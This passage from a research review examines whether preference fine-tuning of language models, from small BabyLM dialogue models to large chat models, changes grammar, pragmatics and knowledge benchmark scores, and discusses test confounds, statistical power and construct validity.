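The gains came with a loss of variety. The team sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning. The diversity score was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit, but only 0.07 to 0.08 when the fixed-data methods used pseudo-labels. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, at 0.22 and 0.25. About 10 per cent of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses", nearly the same rate as the teacher's. Only 0.2 per cent of human summaries did. The judge did not penalise this pattern, so some of the rise in win rates may come from the judge favouring the teacher's style.

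### Separating the data from the objective

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can keep the loss and broaden the data, or keep the data and change the loss. Karouzos and colleagues did both for neighbouring domains. Switching the training data from Reddit to news, with the same loss and teacher, added 15.6 points on news. Changing the loss generally mattered less. One exception was OLMo after pseudo-labelled safety training, which gave safe responses to over 95 per cent of requests with KTO or ORPO, but with DPO to only 75 per cent of cybercrime requests and 63 per cent of violence requests. However, these experiments test the same task in another setting, and summarising news is much closer to summarising Reddit posts than BLiMP is to choosing a child's reply.

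The small-model studies ran only parts of such a test. ContingentChat used the same teacher-edited pairs with two losses and got similar BLiMP scores, but both were preference losses. Liu and colleagues kept the model, the prompts and PPO the same and changed only the reward. Their results show that the reward matters, but not what effect broader conversations would have.

Three further runs with llamalogue would be informative:

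- **Next-token training on the real replies alone.** If grammar scores stay flat here too, the preference loss is not what holds them back.
- **DPO on real and random replies from a much wider range of conversations.** If narrow data are the obstacle, BLiMP scores should rise. If grammar cancels out because both replies come from the same pool, they should stay flat however broad the pool is.
- **DPO on the same children's replies, each paired with an ungrammatical version of itself.** The text would be as narrow as before, but the contrast would now concern grammar. A rise on Zorro would show that narrow text had not been the main obstacle.

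## What do a risen matched score and a flat general score show?

Further runs with llamalogue would be informative only if the tests can detect what the training changes. After DPO on real replies, llamalogue picked the real answer in 68.4 per cent of the dialogue pairs, up from 64.3 per cent. It may have become better at recognising a fitting reply, or it may have learned to exploit how the team built the pairs. Its flat BLiMP score is just as ambiguous, because a model's grammar can change without changing its score.

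### Training on the test task

Padovani and colleagues built the training and test pairs in the same way, setting a child's real reply against a random one. Because they held the test pairs out of training, the model could not have memorised the answers. But any regularity that this method produces will appear in both sets, so the model can learn it in training and use it on the test.

There may be such a regularity. The team dropped pairs in which the child's real reply repeated the caregiver's words, but it seems not to have filtered the random replies in the same way. In one pair, the caregiver says "I think they just throw it on the side". The real reply, "you know what Mom?", shares no word with this remark, while the random reply, "I get this hole", shares "I". A model could get this pair right just by avoiding words the caregiver has used, which is not a useful conversational skill.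 It would be easy to count how many of the 8,000 pairs this rule solves.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied this problem in larger models. Training on the test task means using knowledge about the kind of test during training. The researchers consider this legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but found it distorts comparisons. Among 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, at equal pretraining compute. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, both gaps shrank to half a point.

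The newer models' lead depended on the format of the questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no lead in that format, but when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options as MMLU does, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. The questions had not changed, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

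Their remedy, which (Super)GLUE already uses, is to give every model the same practice before the test. It can't be used to compare llamalogue's dialogue scores before and after DPO, because the DPO run is itself the practice. But it would make the comparison with the challenge baseline fairer. The tuned llamalogue leads the baseline by 10 points on the dialogue test, and training the baseline with DPO on the same 18,000 pairs might close much of that gap.

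Practice can close the gap between models by teaching the weaker ones the ability itself, so a closed gap does not prove that the stronger models were merely familiar with the test. Practice on 600,000 examples could teach a model a fair amount of mathematics. Wang and Heckel's *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) mostly avoids this problem. Each model was trained by reinforcement learning on a single solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, with a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this practice, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by an average of 27 points in published mathematics results. Afterwards the lead almost vanished, so the original model probably already had most of the ability. A version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage,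 so some fine-tuning gains were more than familiarity.

### Checking a matched gain

Researchers could find out what llamalogue learned by keeping the tuned model fixed and changing one part of the dialogue test at a time.

The random replies are the easiest part to change. Researchers could replace them with replies from a few turns later in the same conversation. These are usually on topic but don't answer the remark, so a model that had only learned to match topics would do badly. Using random replies that share no words with the remark would remove the repetition clue. Researchers could also show the model the two replies after an unrelated remark. If it still chose the real reply much more than half the time, it would be responding to something in the reply alone.

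Testing on a new corpus would show whether the gain extends beyond the conversations in CHILDES and the habits of its transcribers. The BabyView home recordings differ somewhat from CHILDES, and telephone calls between adults differ more. Both versions of llamalogue would probably score lower on adult talk, so the important figure is the difference between their scores.

Another test format would be to have the model write its own replies. This is a demanding test because language models often fail to use in one format what they have learned in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to retrieve facts in each of six formats during pretraining. Of the facts that first emerged in another format, 72.3 per cent emerged in multiple choice by the expected point, but only 31.9 per cent did so in sentence completion. Even if llamalogue's written replies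 did not improve, it could still have learned something that it can use only when ranking replies.

Finally, people could read remarks with replies from the tuned and untuned models and judge how well each reply fits, without knowing which model wrote it. Of the checks, this one is closest to the team's actual goal.

### Is the change larger than chance?

A test contains only a sample of the pairs that its makers could have written, so chance plays a part in every score. The standard error estimates how large that part is. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* pairs,

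standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For llamalogue's first dialogue score, the standard error is √(0.643 × 0.357 ÷ 8,000) = 0.0054, or 0.54 points. The gain of 4.1 points is more than seven times as large. When two scores are compared, both vary by chance, so the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of a single score. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

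| Test | Pairs or items | Change after DPO on real replies | Standard error of the difference | Change detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue pairs | 8,000 | +4.1 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| BLiMP | 67,000 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Zorro | 46,000 | −0.7 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| EWoK | 4,374 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

These figures assume that the team used the full version of each public test. If they did, the dialogue gain is far larger than chance would explain, while the BLiMP fall could be due to chance. EWoK has too little statistical power to reliably detect a real gain of two points, so its result can't rule out a small benefit.

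Both models answered the same pairs, but the calculation treats their scores as if they came from different ones. Because the pairs are the same, much of the chance variation cancels out, and the true uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. If llamalogue changed its answer on 5 per cent of the BLiMP pairs, the standard error would be 0.09 points, and even a fall of 0.4 points would be clearly more than chance. Checking this would require comparing the two models' answers pair by pair.

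However, BLiMP's 67,000 pairs are less varied than you might expect from their number, because they come in 67 sets of 1,000 built from templates. If tuning raised scores on some sets and lowered them on others, with a standard deviation of 5 points across sets, the average change would estimate the effect on grammar in general with a standard error of 5 ÷ √67, or about 0.6 points. A fall of 0.4 points would therefore be very weak evidence of a general decline, even if we knew the model's answer to every pair.

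### Variation between runs

Item sampling is only one source of chance variation in the scores. If the team repeated the DPO run with the data in a different order, the new model would score slightly differently, and adding test pairs would not reveal by how much. All six tuned versions scored below the original on Zorro, but they all started from the same copy of llamalogue. If that copy happened to have an unusually high Zorro score, every version would seem to have declined.

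Comparing six tuned models with the original on fifteen measures gives 90 comparisons. Even if tuning had no effect, four or five of them would be expected to pass a 5 per cent test by chance. This is another reason to doubt the rise in entity tracking, which nobody had predicted.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how unstable benchmark scores are during pretraining. Among the last 30 saved copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, scores on ARC Challenge varied by as much as 1.7 points. The team also trained twenty such models, ten with different random starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores differed a lot between these runs also tended to vary a lot between the last copies of a single run. Researchers with only one run can therefore roughly estimate the noise from its last few copies, and averaging those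 copies' scores reduces it.

Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. They define its noise as the standard deviation of the scores from one model's last training checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well whether a benchmark would rank small models in the same order as larger ones trained on the same data (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise did so alone.

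Adding questions did not always improve the ratio, which was better for a selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects than for the full test. These results come from pretraining, and preference tuning may be more or less noisy. They still show why using many test questions is no substitute for repeated runs.

### Floor effects

A test can also stay flat because the model is too weak for it. In the simplest case, a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the pairs and guesses the rest, so its score in per cent is 50 + 50*k*. Llamalogue's EWoK score of 50.19 would mean it knew about 0.4 per cent of the answers. If tuning raised this share to 2 per cent, a fivefold increase, its score would rise only to 51. EWoK would almost certainly not detect that gain, and COMPS, where llamalogue scored 51.6, has the same problem.

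Real models do not guess at random, however. A model may average 50 per cent because it prefers the right sentence in nearly every pair of one type and the wrong one in nearly every pair of another. Scores for each type would show whether tuning had improved one part of grammar and damaged another.

A more sensitive measure would also help. Heineman and colleagues replaced the share of correct answers with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. The improvement was especially large on tasks that small models can't do at all.

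Bits per byte would be misleading after DPO because, as Ren and Sutherland found, DPO can lower the probability of both good and bad replies. For minimal pairs, the average difference in log probability between the two sentences is a better measure, because a general loss of probability affects both sentences and largely cancels out. If that difference grew while the number of correct answers stayed the same, tuning would have improved the model's grammar without yet changing which sentence it preferred.

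### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Even a precise test may measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes construct validity as how well a benchmark score supports claims about the ability of interest. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to assess tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

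Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is a weaker relation with tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example of convergent evidence. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should converge to some degree. In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a systematic check in which researchers measure several abilities by several methods and compare the correlations. Scores for one ability measured by two methods should correlate more strongly than scores for two abilities measured by one method. Otherwise, the scores may mostly reflect the method.

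Published benchmarks often lack such evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles, mostly recent, that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences.

- 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity.
- 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the first step towards convergent evidence.
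- 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). BLiMP and Zorro were also published elsewhere, so these figures describe common practice rather than the quality of those two tests.

By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the flat BLiMP score partly supports the dialogue test. If both scores had risen, the dialogue test might have been measuring general language skill. The flat score is therefore discriminant evidence, but the dialogue test also needs convergent evidence, which would come from agreement with a different kind of test of fitting replies, such as ratings by people. The two versions of the dialogue test differ only in how they match the length of the replies, so their agreement is hardly convergent evidence.

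### Grammatical speech and grammatical knowledge

The word "grammar" raises the same problem. Some caregiver rewards made models' freely generated speech more grammatical without raising their minimal-pair scores, and researchers disagree about whether such models have learned any grammar.

The argument for minimal pairs is that they test generalisation. A model can avoid mistakes by keeping to sentences like "he is a turtle", but BLiMP tests it on sentences unlike those it was rewarded for. Liu and colleagues accept that their flat results matter for this reason, and suggest that the caregiver rewards did not produce general grammatical knowledge, or at least not the kind these benchmarks measure.

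The qualification matters because the benchmarks cover few of the errors that children make and perhaps few of those that small models make. Liu and colleagues compare the dispute to an older one about children. Michael Tomasello argued in 2000 that young children do not yet have adult-like syntax, and Cynthia Fisher replied that abstract syntactic knowledge does play a role. Both disputes are hard to settle because a learner can produce many correct sentences from familiar patterns.

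Critics have also questioned minimal pairs themselves. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues (2023), who objected to BLiMP's repetitive templates, compared models trained on child-directed speech with models that only count sequences of up to five words, and found no clear advantage for the former. If so, a model can score respectably without knowing much syntax. Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) want tests with natural sentences and patterns in which only some words are fixed, because speakers' knowledge of a language includes much that general rules do not cover. Bazin and colleagues cite Leivada and colleagues (2024), who object that people can judge a single sentence without seeing a faulty twin, so models are tested on an easier task than people can manage. They also cite a defence by Hu and colleagues (2026), who argue that a sentence's probability depends mostly on its meaning, and that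 comparing two sentences with the same meaning removes that influence.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, provide the clearest evidence that the two kinds of test can give different results. They trained five Llama models of the same design, each on a different set of 10 million words. Each model then completed 100 sentence openings three times. Half of the openings came from children's speech ("I like to play with my") and half from educational web pages ("It is one of the most"). They left out openings that were frequent in the training text so that the models could not simply recite it. They used a language model, Qwen3-4B, to judge whether each completed sentence was acceptable.

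| Training text | Acceptable, child openings | Acceptable, web openings | BLiMP | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| Mixed BabyLM corpus | 80.9% | 37.5% | 67.4% | 81.0% |
| Educational web text | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Web text, sentences of up to six words | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| Synthetic child-adult dialogue | 91.4% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 68.8% |

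The model trained on educational web text had the best BLiMP score and wrote the fewest acceptable sentences, even from web openings. Across the five models, BLiMP and Zorro scores correlate at 0.92, and the two sets of acceptable-sentence scores correlate at 0.83. But every correlation between a minimal-pair test and a writing test is negative, from −0.11 to −0.78. Five models are too few for precise estimates, but these negative correlations are the opposite of what Campbell and Fiske's check requires of two methods that measure the same ability.

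Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that the usual benchmarks underestimate what child-directed speech offers a learner. They call minimal-pair scores "comprehension", although the model only assigns probabilities to sentences and doesn't have to show that it understands them. Some of the difference in writing probably comes from sentence length, since the web model ended up writing sentences of 15 to 20 words, which leave more room for mistakes. On web openings, the model trained on short web sentences did nearly as well as the one trained on child-directed speech, with overlapping confidence intervals. On child openings, it remained far behind, so length can't be the whole explanation. The judge also assessed only whether a sentence was well formed and made sense by itself, so a model can do well by always giving simple, safe answers.

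The production results therefore show that training can change how often a model's speech is grammatical, but not that the model has learned a rule. Liu and colleagues propose collecting the errors that children and models make and building targeted tests from them. For example, a test could pair "he a lion" with "he is a lion", using nouns and openings that never occurred in the model's rewarded speech. The difference in length affects the sentences' probabilities, but by much the same amount before and after tuning, so a shift towards the correct sentence would be good evidence of a learned rule.

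### A study that could detect transfer

The study should start with models from several separate pretraining runs, all scoring well above chance on both grammar and knowledge but with room to improve. Researchers would use DPO to train one copy of each model to prefer fitting replies to random ones. A second copy would get only next-token training on the fitting replies. They would train a third copy on preferences about some grammar rules and test it on others. If even this third copy did not improve, the tests or the method would probably be too weak to show transfer from dialogue.

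Each ability needs at least two kinds of test. For dialogue, these could be pairs from a new corpus in which the wrong reply is also on topic, and blind human ratings of what the models write. For grammar, they could be the Zorro benchmark, pairs built from the models' own errors, and the grammaticality of text the models generate freely. The researchers would record log-probability differences as well as correct answers, and average the scores of the last few saved copies of each model.

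The number of runs needed depends on how small a gain the researchers want to detect. If the gain from tuning varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting an average gain of 1 point with 80 per cent power takes about ten runs, and detecting half a point takes more than thirty. That many runs is feasible for models of this size. The researchers should decide in advance how large a gain would matter, and treat a flat score as evidence against transfer only if its confidence interval excludes a gain of that size.

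## Does the split appear in large language models?

Large chat models start well above chance on most tests, so a flat score is less likely to be a floor effect than in a small model. Researchers have tuned these models on questions about implied meaning and on people's general preferences between answers. In most of these experiments, scores on the tests closest to the training goal rose by several points, while scores on knowledge tests changed by about two points or less. Reasoning, coding and safety scores varied more, and some changed as much as the scores the researchers hoped to raise.

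### Ranking answers to social questions

In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran what seems to be the first preference-tuning study of pragmatics. They used multiple-choice questions about social situations. In one, a man called Austin gets a bad sunburn and stays indoors, and the question is how he will feel. For DPO, Wu and colleagues used the answer that each question's makers considered best as the chosen response and another option as the rejected one. Wu and colleagues argue that ranking suits social questions better than imitation, because the other options are often less apt without being wrong.

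The team tuned three chat models: Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion. The training questions came from either SocialIQA, which has 33,410 questions about everyday social life, or PUB, which has 18,627 about implied meaning, presupposition and reference. For comparison, the team also ran supervised fine-tuning on the best answers alone.

A model can pick the right option and still respond badly when it has to write its own answer, so Wu and colleagues mainly tested free answers. GPT-4 scored each answer and the official best answer from 1 to 10, and the team used the ratio of the two totals, corrected for length. Models tuned with DPO beat those tuned with supervised fine-tuning in nearly every combination of model, training set and test set. The gain also extended to pragmatics tests the models weren't trained on. For example, the 13-billion-parameter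 model did better on SocialIQA's test questions after training on PUB than after training on SocialIQA itself.

Twelve people then ranked four answers to each of 192 scenarios, with 4 points for the best and 1 for the worst. DPO raised the average from 2.44 to 2.81 for the larger Llama model and from 2.33 to 2.66 for Pythia. The smaller Llama model's gain, from 2.75 to 2.81, is too small to mean much. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average for all three models. Each scenario had only one rater, so we can't tell how well raters agree, but the llamalogue study lacked this kind of human evidence altogether.

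Wu and colleagues also used DPO to tune a model that describes a picture so that a listener can pick it out from others. The listener's first guess was right 31.0 per cent of the time before tuning and 31.9 per cent after. The listener and the program that ranked the training captions were both versions of CLIP, an image-matching program, so even this small gain came on a test that closely matched the training goal.

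### The exception on science questions

The team then checked six general tests. These are the results for the smaller Llama model after training on SocialIQA, in per cent:

| Test | Before | After DPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.4 | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 37.0 | 37.3 | 36.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.2 | 23.4 | 20.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 83.0 | 81.1 |
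| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 53.2 | 58.4 | 52.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

The MMLU, AGIEval and GSM8K scores after DPO fit the split, but the science scores don't. The rise on ARC-Challenge is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared for all three models and both training sets, with gains of 0.5 to 5.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score slightly in all six cases. Both methods used the same questions and best answers, so the gain must depend on the contrast with the other options.

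One possible cause is a shared format, though nobody has tested this. DPO on multiple-choice options trains almost the same comparison of answer probabilities that evaluators usually use to score ARC. MMLU usually requires the letter of the answer and GSM8K a worked solution, and the DPO pairs train neither. If so, ARC partly matched the training, even though its subject was unrelated.

However, format may not fully explain the gains. SocialIQA and PUB both supply multiple-choice options, but SocialIQA produced the larger gain on ARC-Challenge for every model. SocialIQA has nearly twice as many questions as PUB, and it tests everyday common sense, which might help with school science. Researchers could test the format explanation by listing the options in each ARC question and asking for a letter. If the gain remained, the models would probably have become better at answering the questions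 themselves.

### Training with written reasoning

How closely a test resembles the training data matters even within pragmatics. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained small models to interpret indirect answers. If someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and hears "Can birds fly?", the implied answer is yes. In the simplest version of their DPO data, the chosen response was the correct label, "yes" or "no", and the rejected response was the other label. They measured performance with F1, which combines how many of the model's answers are correct with how many of the correct answers it finds. Gemma 2 2B's average F1 on held-out questions of this kind rose from 69.6 to 88.5, while its average on three tests of inference, mostly with figurative language, fell from 59.0 to 57.7.

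Adding a written explanation to each label helped with some other pragmatic tasks. On a presupposition test, F1 was 17.4 before training, 26.0 after DPO on labels and 51.5 after DPO on explanations and labels. But average recall, the share of cases the model got right for each possible answer, averaged over those answers, rose only from 50.6 to 55.8 with explanations. Much of the gain in F1 may come from the model balancing its answers better rather than understanding presupposition better. The average on the inference tests was 58.8 after DPO with explanations, still no better than before training.

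Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, had newer models produce their own training material. Each model invented situations with an implied meaning and filtered out the poor ones. It then answered the rest, with an instruction to compare what the speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. The team removed the instruction and trained the model on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, then used GRPO to reward new answers that the original model judged correct. Neither stage used preference pairs.

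| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (implied meaning) | 73.4 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 85.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 71.6 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| MATH-500 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.3 | 55.2 | 55.8 | 56.0 |

Across three pragmatic tests, including PragMega, the smaller model gained an average of 5.4 points and the larger one gained 5.5. The larger model came within a point of the available human scores on all three.

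These figures are weaker evidence of the split than they appear, because two of the general tests could hardly have shown an improvement. On MATH-500, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right. The models already solved 487 of the 500 problems by that measure, so they had almost no room to improve. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, too few to reliably show a small improvement.

Most of the pragmatic gain also came before the reward stage. When Park and colleagues repeated the training of the larger model three times, the average over the three tests rose from 78.7 to 83.0 after supervised fine-tuning and then to 83.6 after GRPO. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on self-written reasoning than about preference fine-tuning.

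The team also ran a version of Wu and colleagues' DPO method, using SocialIQA for training. Qwen3-8B's PragMega score fell from 73.4 to 67.5, and its scores on the other two tests fell slightly. PragMega has so few questions that both PragMega scores have a standard error of more than 3 points, so the drop could be chance. The method also differed slightly from the original, because Park and colleagues had to add written reasoning to suit a reasoning model. Still, DPO's gains on Llama 2 do not seem to carry over reliably to a model that is already much better at pragmatics.

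### Learning from dialogue games

Questions with fixed answers test only part of communication. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 models on games that players can win only by making themselves understood. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word such as "ugly" without using "unattractive" or other forbidden words, and the partner guesses it. A program checks whether the players followed the rules and won, so the feedback doesn't require a judge.

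The team trained on seven games and tested on new rounds of those games and on other games, such as Codenames and finding a way around a map. The game score is the percentage of games that the model plays to the end by the rules, multiplied by the quality of its play in those games. Supervised fine-tuning used successful games played by various models. The team then applied DPO to the fine-tuned model, using pairs of either whole dialogues or single turns. GRPO instead had the model play each round eight times and rewarded the better games.

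| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained games | New games | General questions | Following instructions | Language diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 | 38.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 | 40.4 |
| Then DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 | 36.2 |
| Then DPO on turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 | 36.1 |
| GRPO from the original model | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 | 38.7 |
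| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 | 37.3 |

The general questions come from MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The diagnostics test judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, including cases that depend on grammar. Horst and colleagues use them to measure formal competence.

DPO does not show the split here. It lowered the fine-tuned model's score on the trained games by about 7 points, and also lowered its scores on the diagnostics and general questions. Only instruction following improved. Horst and colleagues suspect overfitting, or a known weakness of DPO that can make the chosen responses less likely along with the rejected ones. Most of the loss on general questions had already happened during supervised fine-tuning.

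GRPO comes closest to the pattern in the small-model studies, because it improved play and left the other skills nearly unchanged. But it improved scores more on new games (9.3 points) than on the trained ones (5.5 points), so the model learned something more general than how to play seven games. Part of what it learned was probably to follow the rules. The share of new games that it finished without breaking them rose from 54.5 to 67.4 per cent, which would have added almost 6 points to the score even if the quality of play had stayed the same. GRPO also carried over well to a new domain in the summarisation experiments of Karouzos and colleagues.

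GRPO also restored the fine-tuned model's score on general questions, from 30.0 to 42.8. Games like Taboo can't have retaught it thousands of facts, so the score had probably dropped because supervised fine-tuning made the model's knowledge harder to use, not because it erased that knowledge. For example, the model may have responded to questions in the format of the games instead of answering them.

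In a 70-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning improved performance on new games as well as trained ones, but the score on general questions still fell, from 60.6 to 44.9. DPO then lowered the diagnostic score from 47.7 to 37.7 or 39.2, depending on the preference pairs used. The team lacked the resources to run GRPO at this size.

### Nothing lost or nothing gained?

Wu and colleagues describe a gain in pragmatics with almost no loss of general ability. Park and colleagues conclude that their training preserves general abilities, and Horst and colleagues recommend GRPO because it improves play without a loss of skills. All three teams treat flat general scores as a good result. Padovani and colleagues found much the same pattern after DPO on children's real replies, but called their results slightly underwhelming.

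A chat model has already learned grammar and a great deal about the world from trillions of tokens of text, and its developers worry that further training will damage those abilities. The BabyLM researchers hoped that interaction would help a model learn language in the first place, as it seems to help children. An unchanged test score is therefore a success for the chat model's developers but a disappointment for the BabyLM researchers.

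Showing that training did not lower scores takes as much precision as showing that it did not raise them. Park and colleagues used a tenth of MMLU-Pro, about 1,200 questions. If we treat the scores before and after training as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. The smaller model's 0.9-point fall is then compatible with anything from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.7. The larger model's 2.2-point rise could also be chance.

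### How much pragmatic ability comes from pretraining?

If a model can already interpret implied meaning after pretraining, later tuning may mainly affect how well it shows this ability. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models, including versions of the same model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Its test, AltPrag, gives a conversation and two possible replies. For example, when a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?", one reply admits to having slacked off lately, and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

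GPT-4.1 compared each explanation with a human-checked reference and scored it out of 10. Pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and models after DPO generally reached 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose the DPO version over the supervised version in 55 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Supervised fine-tuning didn't always help. For OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, GPT-4.1 chose the pretrained model's explanation 56.7 per cent of the time.

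These DPO stages used preference data on general assistant tasks and were not designed to teach pragmatics in particular. The higher scores may show that general tuning transfers to a communicative skill, but they may also reflect better writing, because AltPrag requires a clear explanatory paragraph and writing such paragraphs is a large part of what general preference tuning teaches. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, but people may also favour a better-written explanation.

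A test with short answers depends less on writing skill. Yu and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which models decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no. Pretrained OLMo 2 models scored between 70.5 and 75.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for GPT-3 in the original experiment. Much of this ability therefore comes from pretraining. If researchers repeated the same test after each later training stage, they could see how much of the rise on AltPrag comes from better interpretation and how much from better explanation.

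Finished models are unsuitable for such comparisons because later training may target the tests themselves. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, describes a final reinforcement learning stage for the 32-billion-parameter model. The developers trained it on the mathematics collections GSM8K and MATH, and on prompts with explicit constraints, to raise its scores on those tests. GSM8K is therefore a matched benchmark for that stage, and a high score in the finished model is weak evidence of what DPO contributed. *Olmo 3* (2025) also separates supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, for both its reasoning models and its ordinary chat models.

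### Tuning on general preferences

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, isolated the preference stage in an earlier open model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. They ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, starting from the supervised version each time. The preferences came from people's choices between answers, votes on websites, or a language model's judgements. UltraFeedback contains a model's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, and Chatbot Arena contains the choices of volunteers who compared two chatbots. In the table below, knowledge is the score on MMLU, truthfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, and each of the other columns averages two or more tests.

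| Tülu 2 13B | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| PPO, UltraFeedback | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 |
| DPO, Chatbot Arena 2024 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

MMLU scores stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 across all 14 datasets, while the best dataset raised instruction following by 8.6 points and truthfulness by 12.7. Training can change the MMLU score, since supervised fine-tuning had earlier raised it from 52.0 to 55.4. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference tuning on existing data helps most with chat abilities and style, and does much less to teach new facts.

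The truthfulness gain is consistent with this. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, so a model can score higher by becoming less likely to repeat them, even if it has learned no new facts.

Coding and safety scores can change a lot even though neither is the main goal of the tuning. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data lowered the safety score by almost 34 points, and Ivison and colleagues infer that the volunteers tended to prefer the more toxic answers. A drop like this would follow if preference tuning changes whatever differs, on average, between chosen and rejected responses. The split is therefore mainly between properties that the preferences favour or disfavour and those they have little to do with, such as most factual knowledge.

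Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, mostly because of better reasoning, coding and safety, but neither method had a clear advantage on MMLU. Better feedback from a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the GSM8K score from 53 to 58, but raised the average over all the tests only from 62.2 to 62.8.

The pattern also depends on when training stops. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, tuned models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters on about 73,000 general preference pairs. They compared each model's chat answers with those of its supervised version and tracked its average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. With DPO, the version of the 360-million-parameter model that won the most chat comparisons (71.8 per cent) averaged 35.0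 per cent accuracy on the ten tests. The most accurate version averaged 36.6 per cent but won only 57.1 per cent of its chat comparisons. A researcher who reports only the version with the best chat score may therefore find a loss of accuracy that a less heavily tuned version would avoid.

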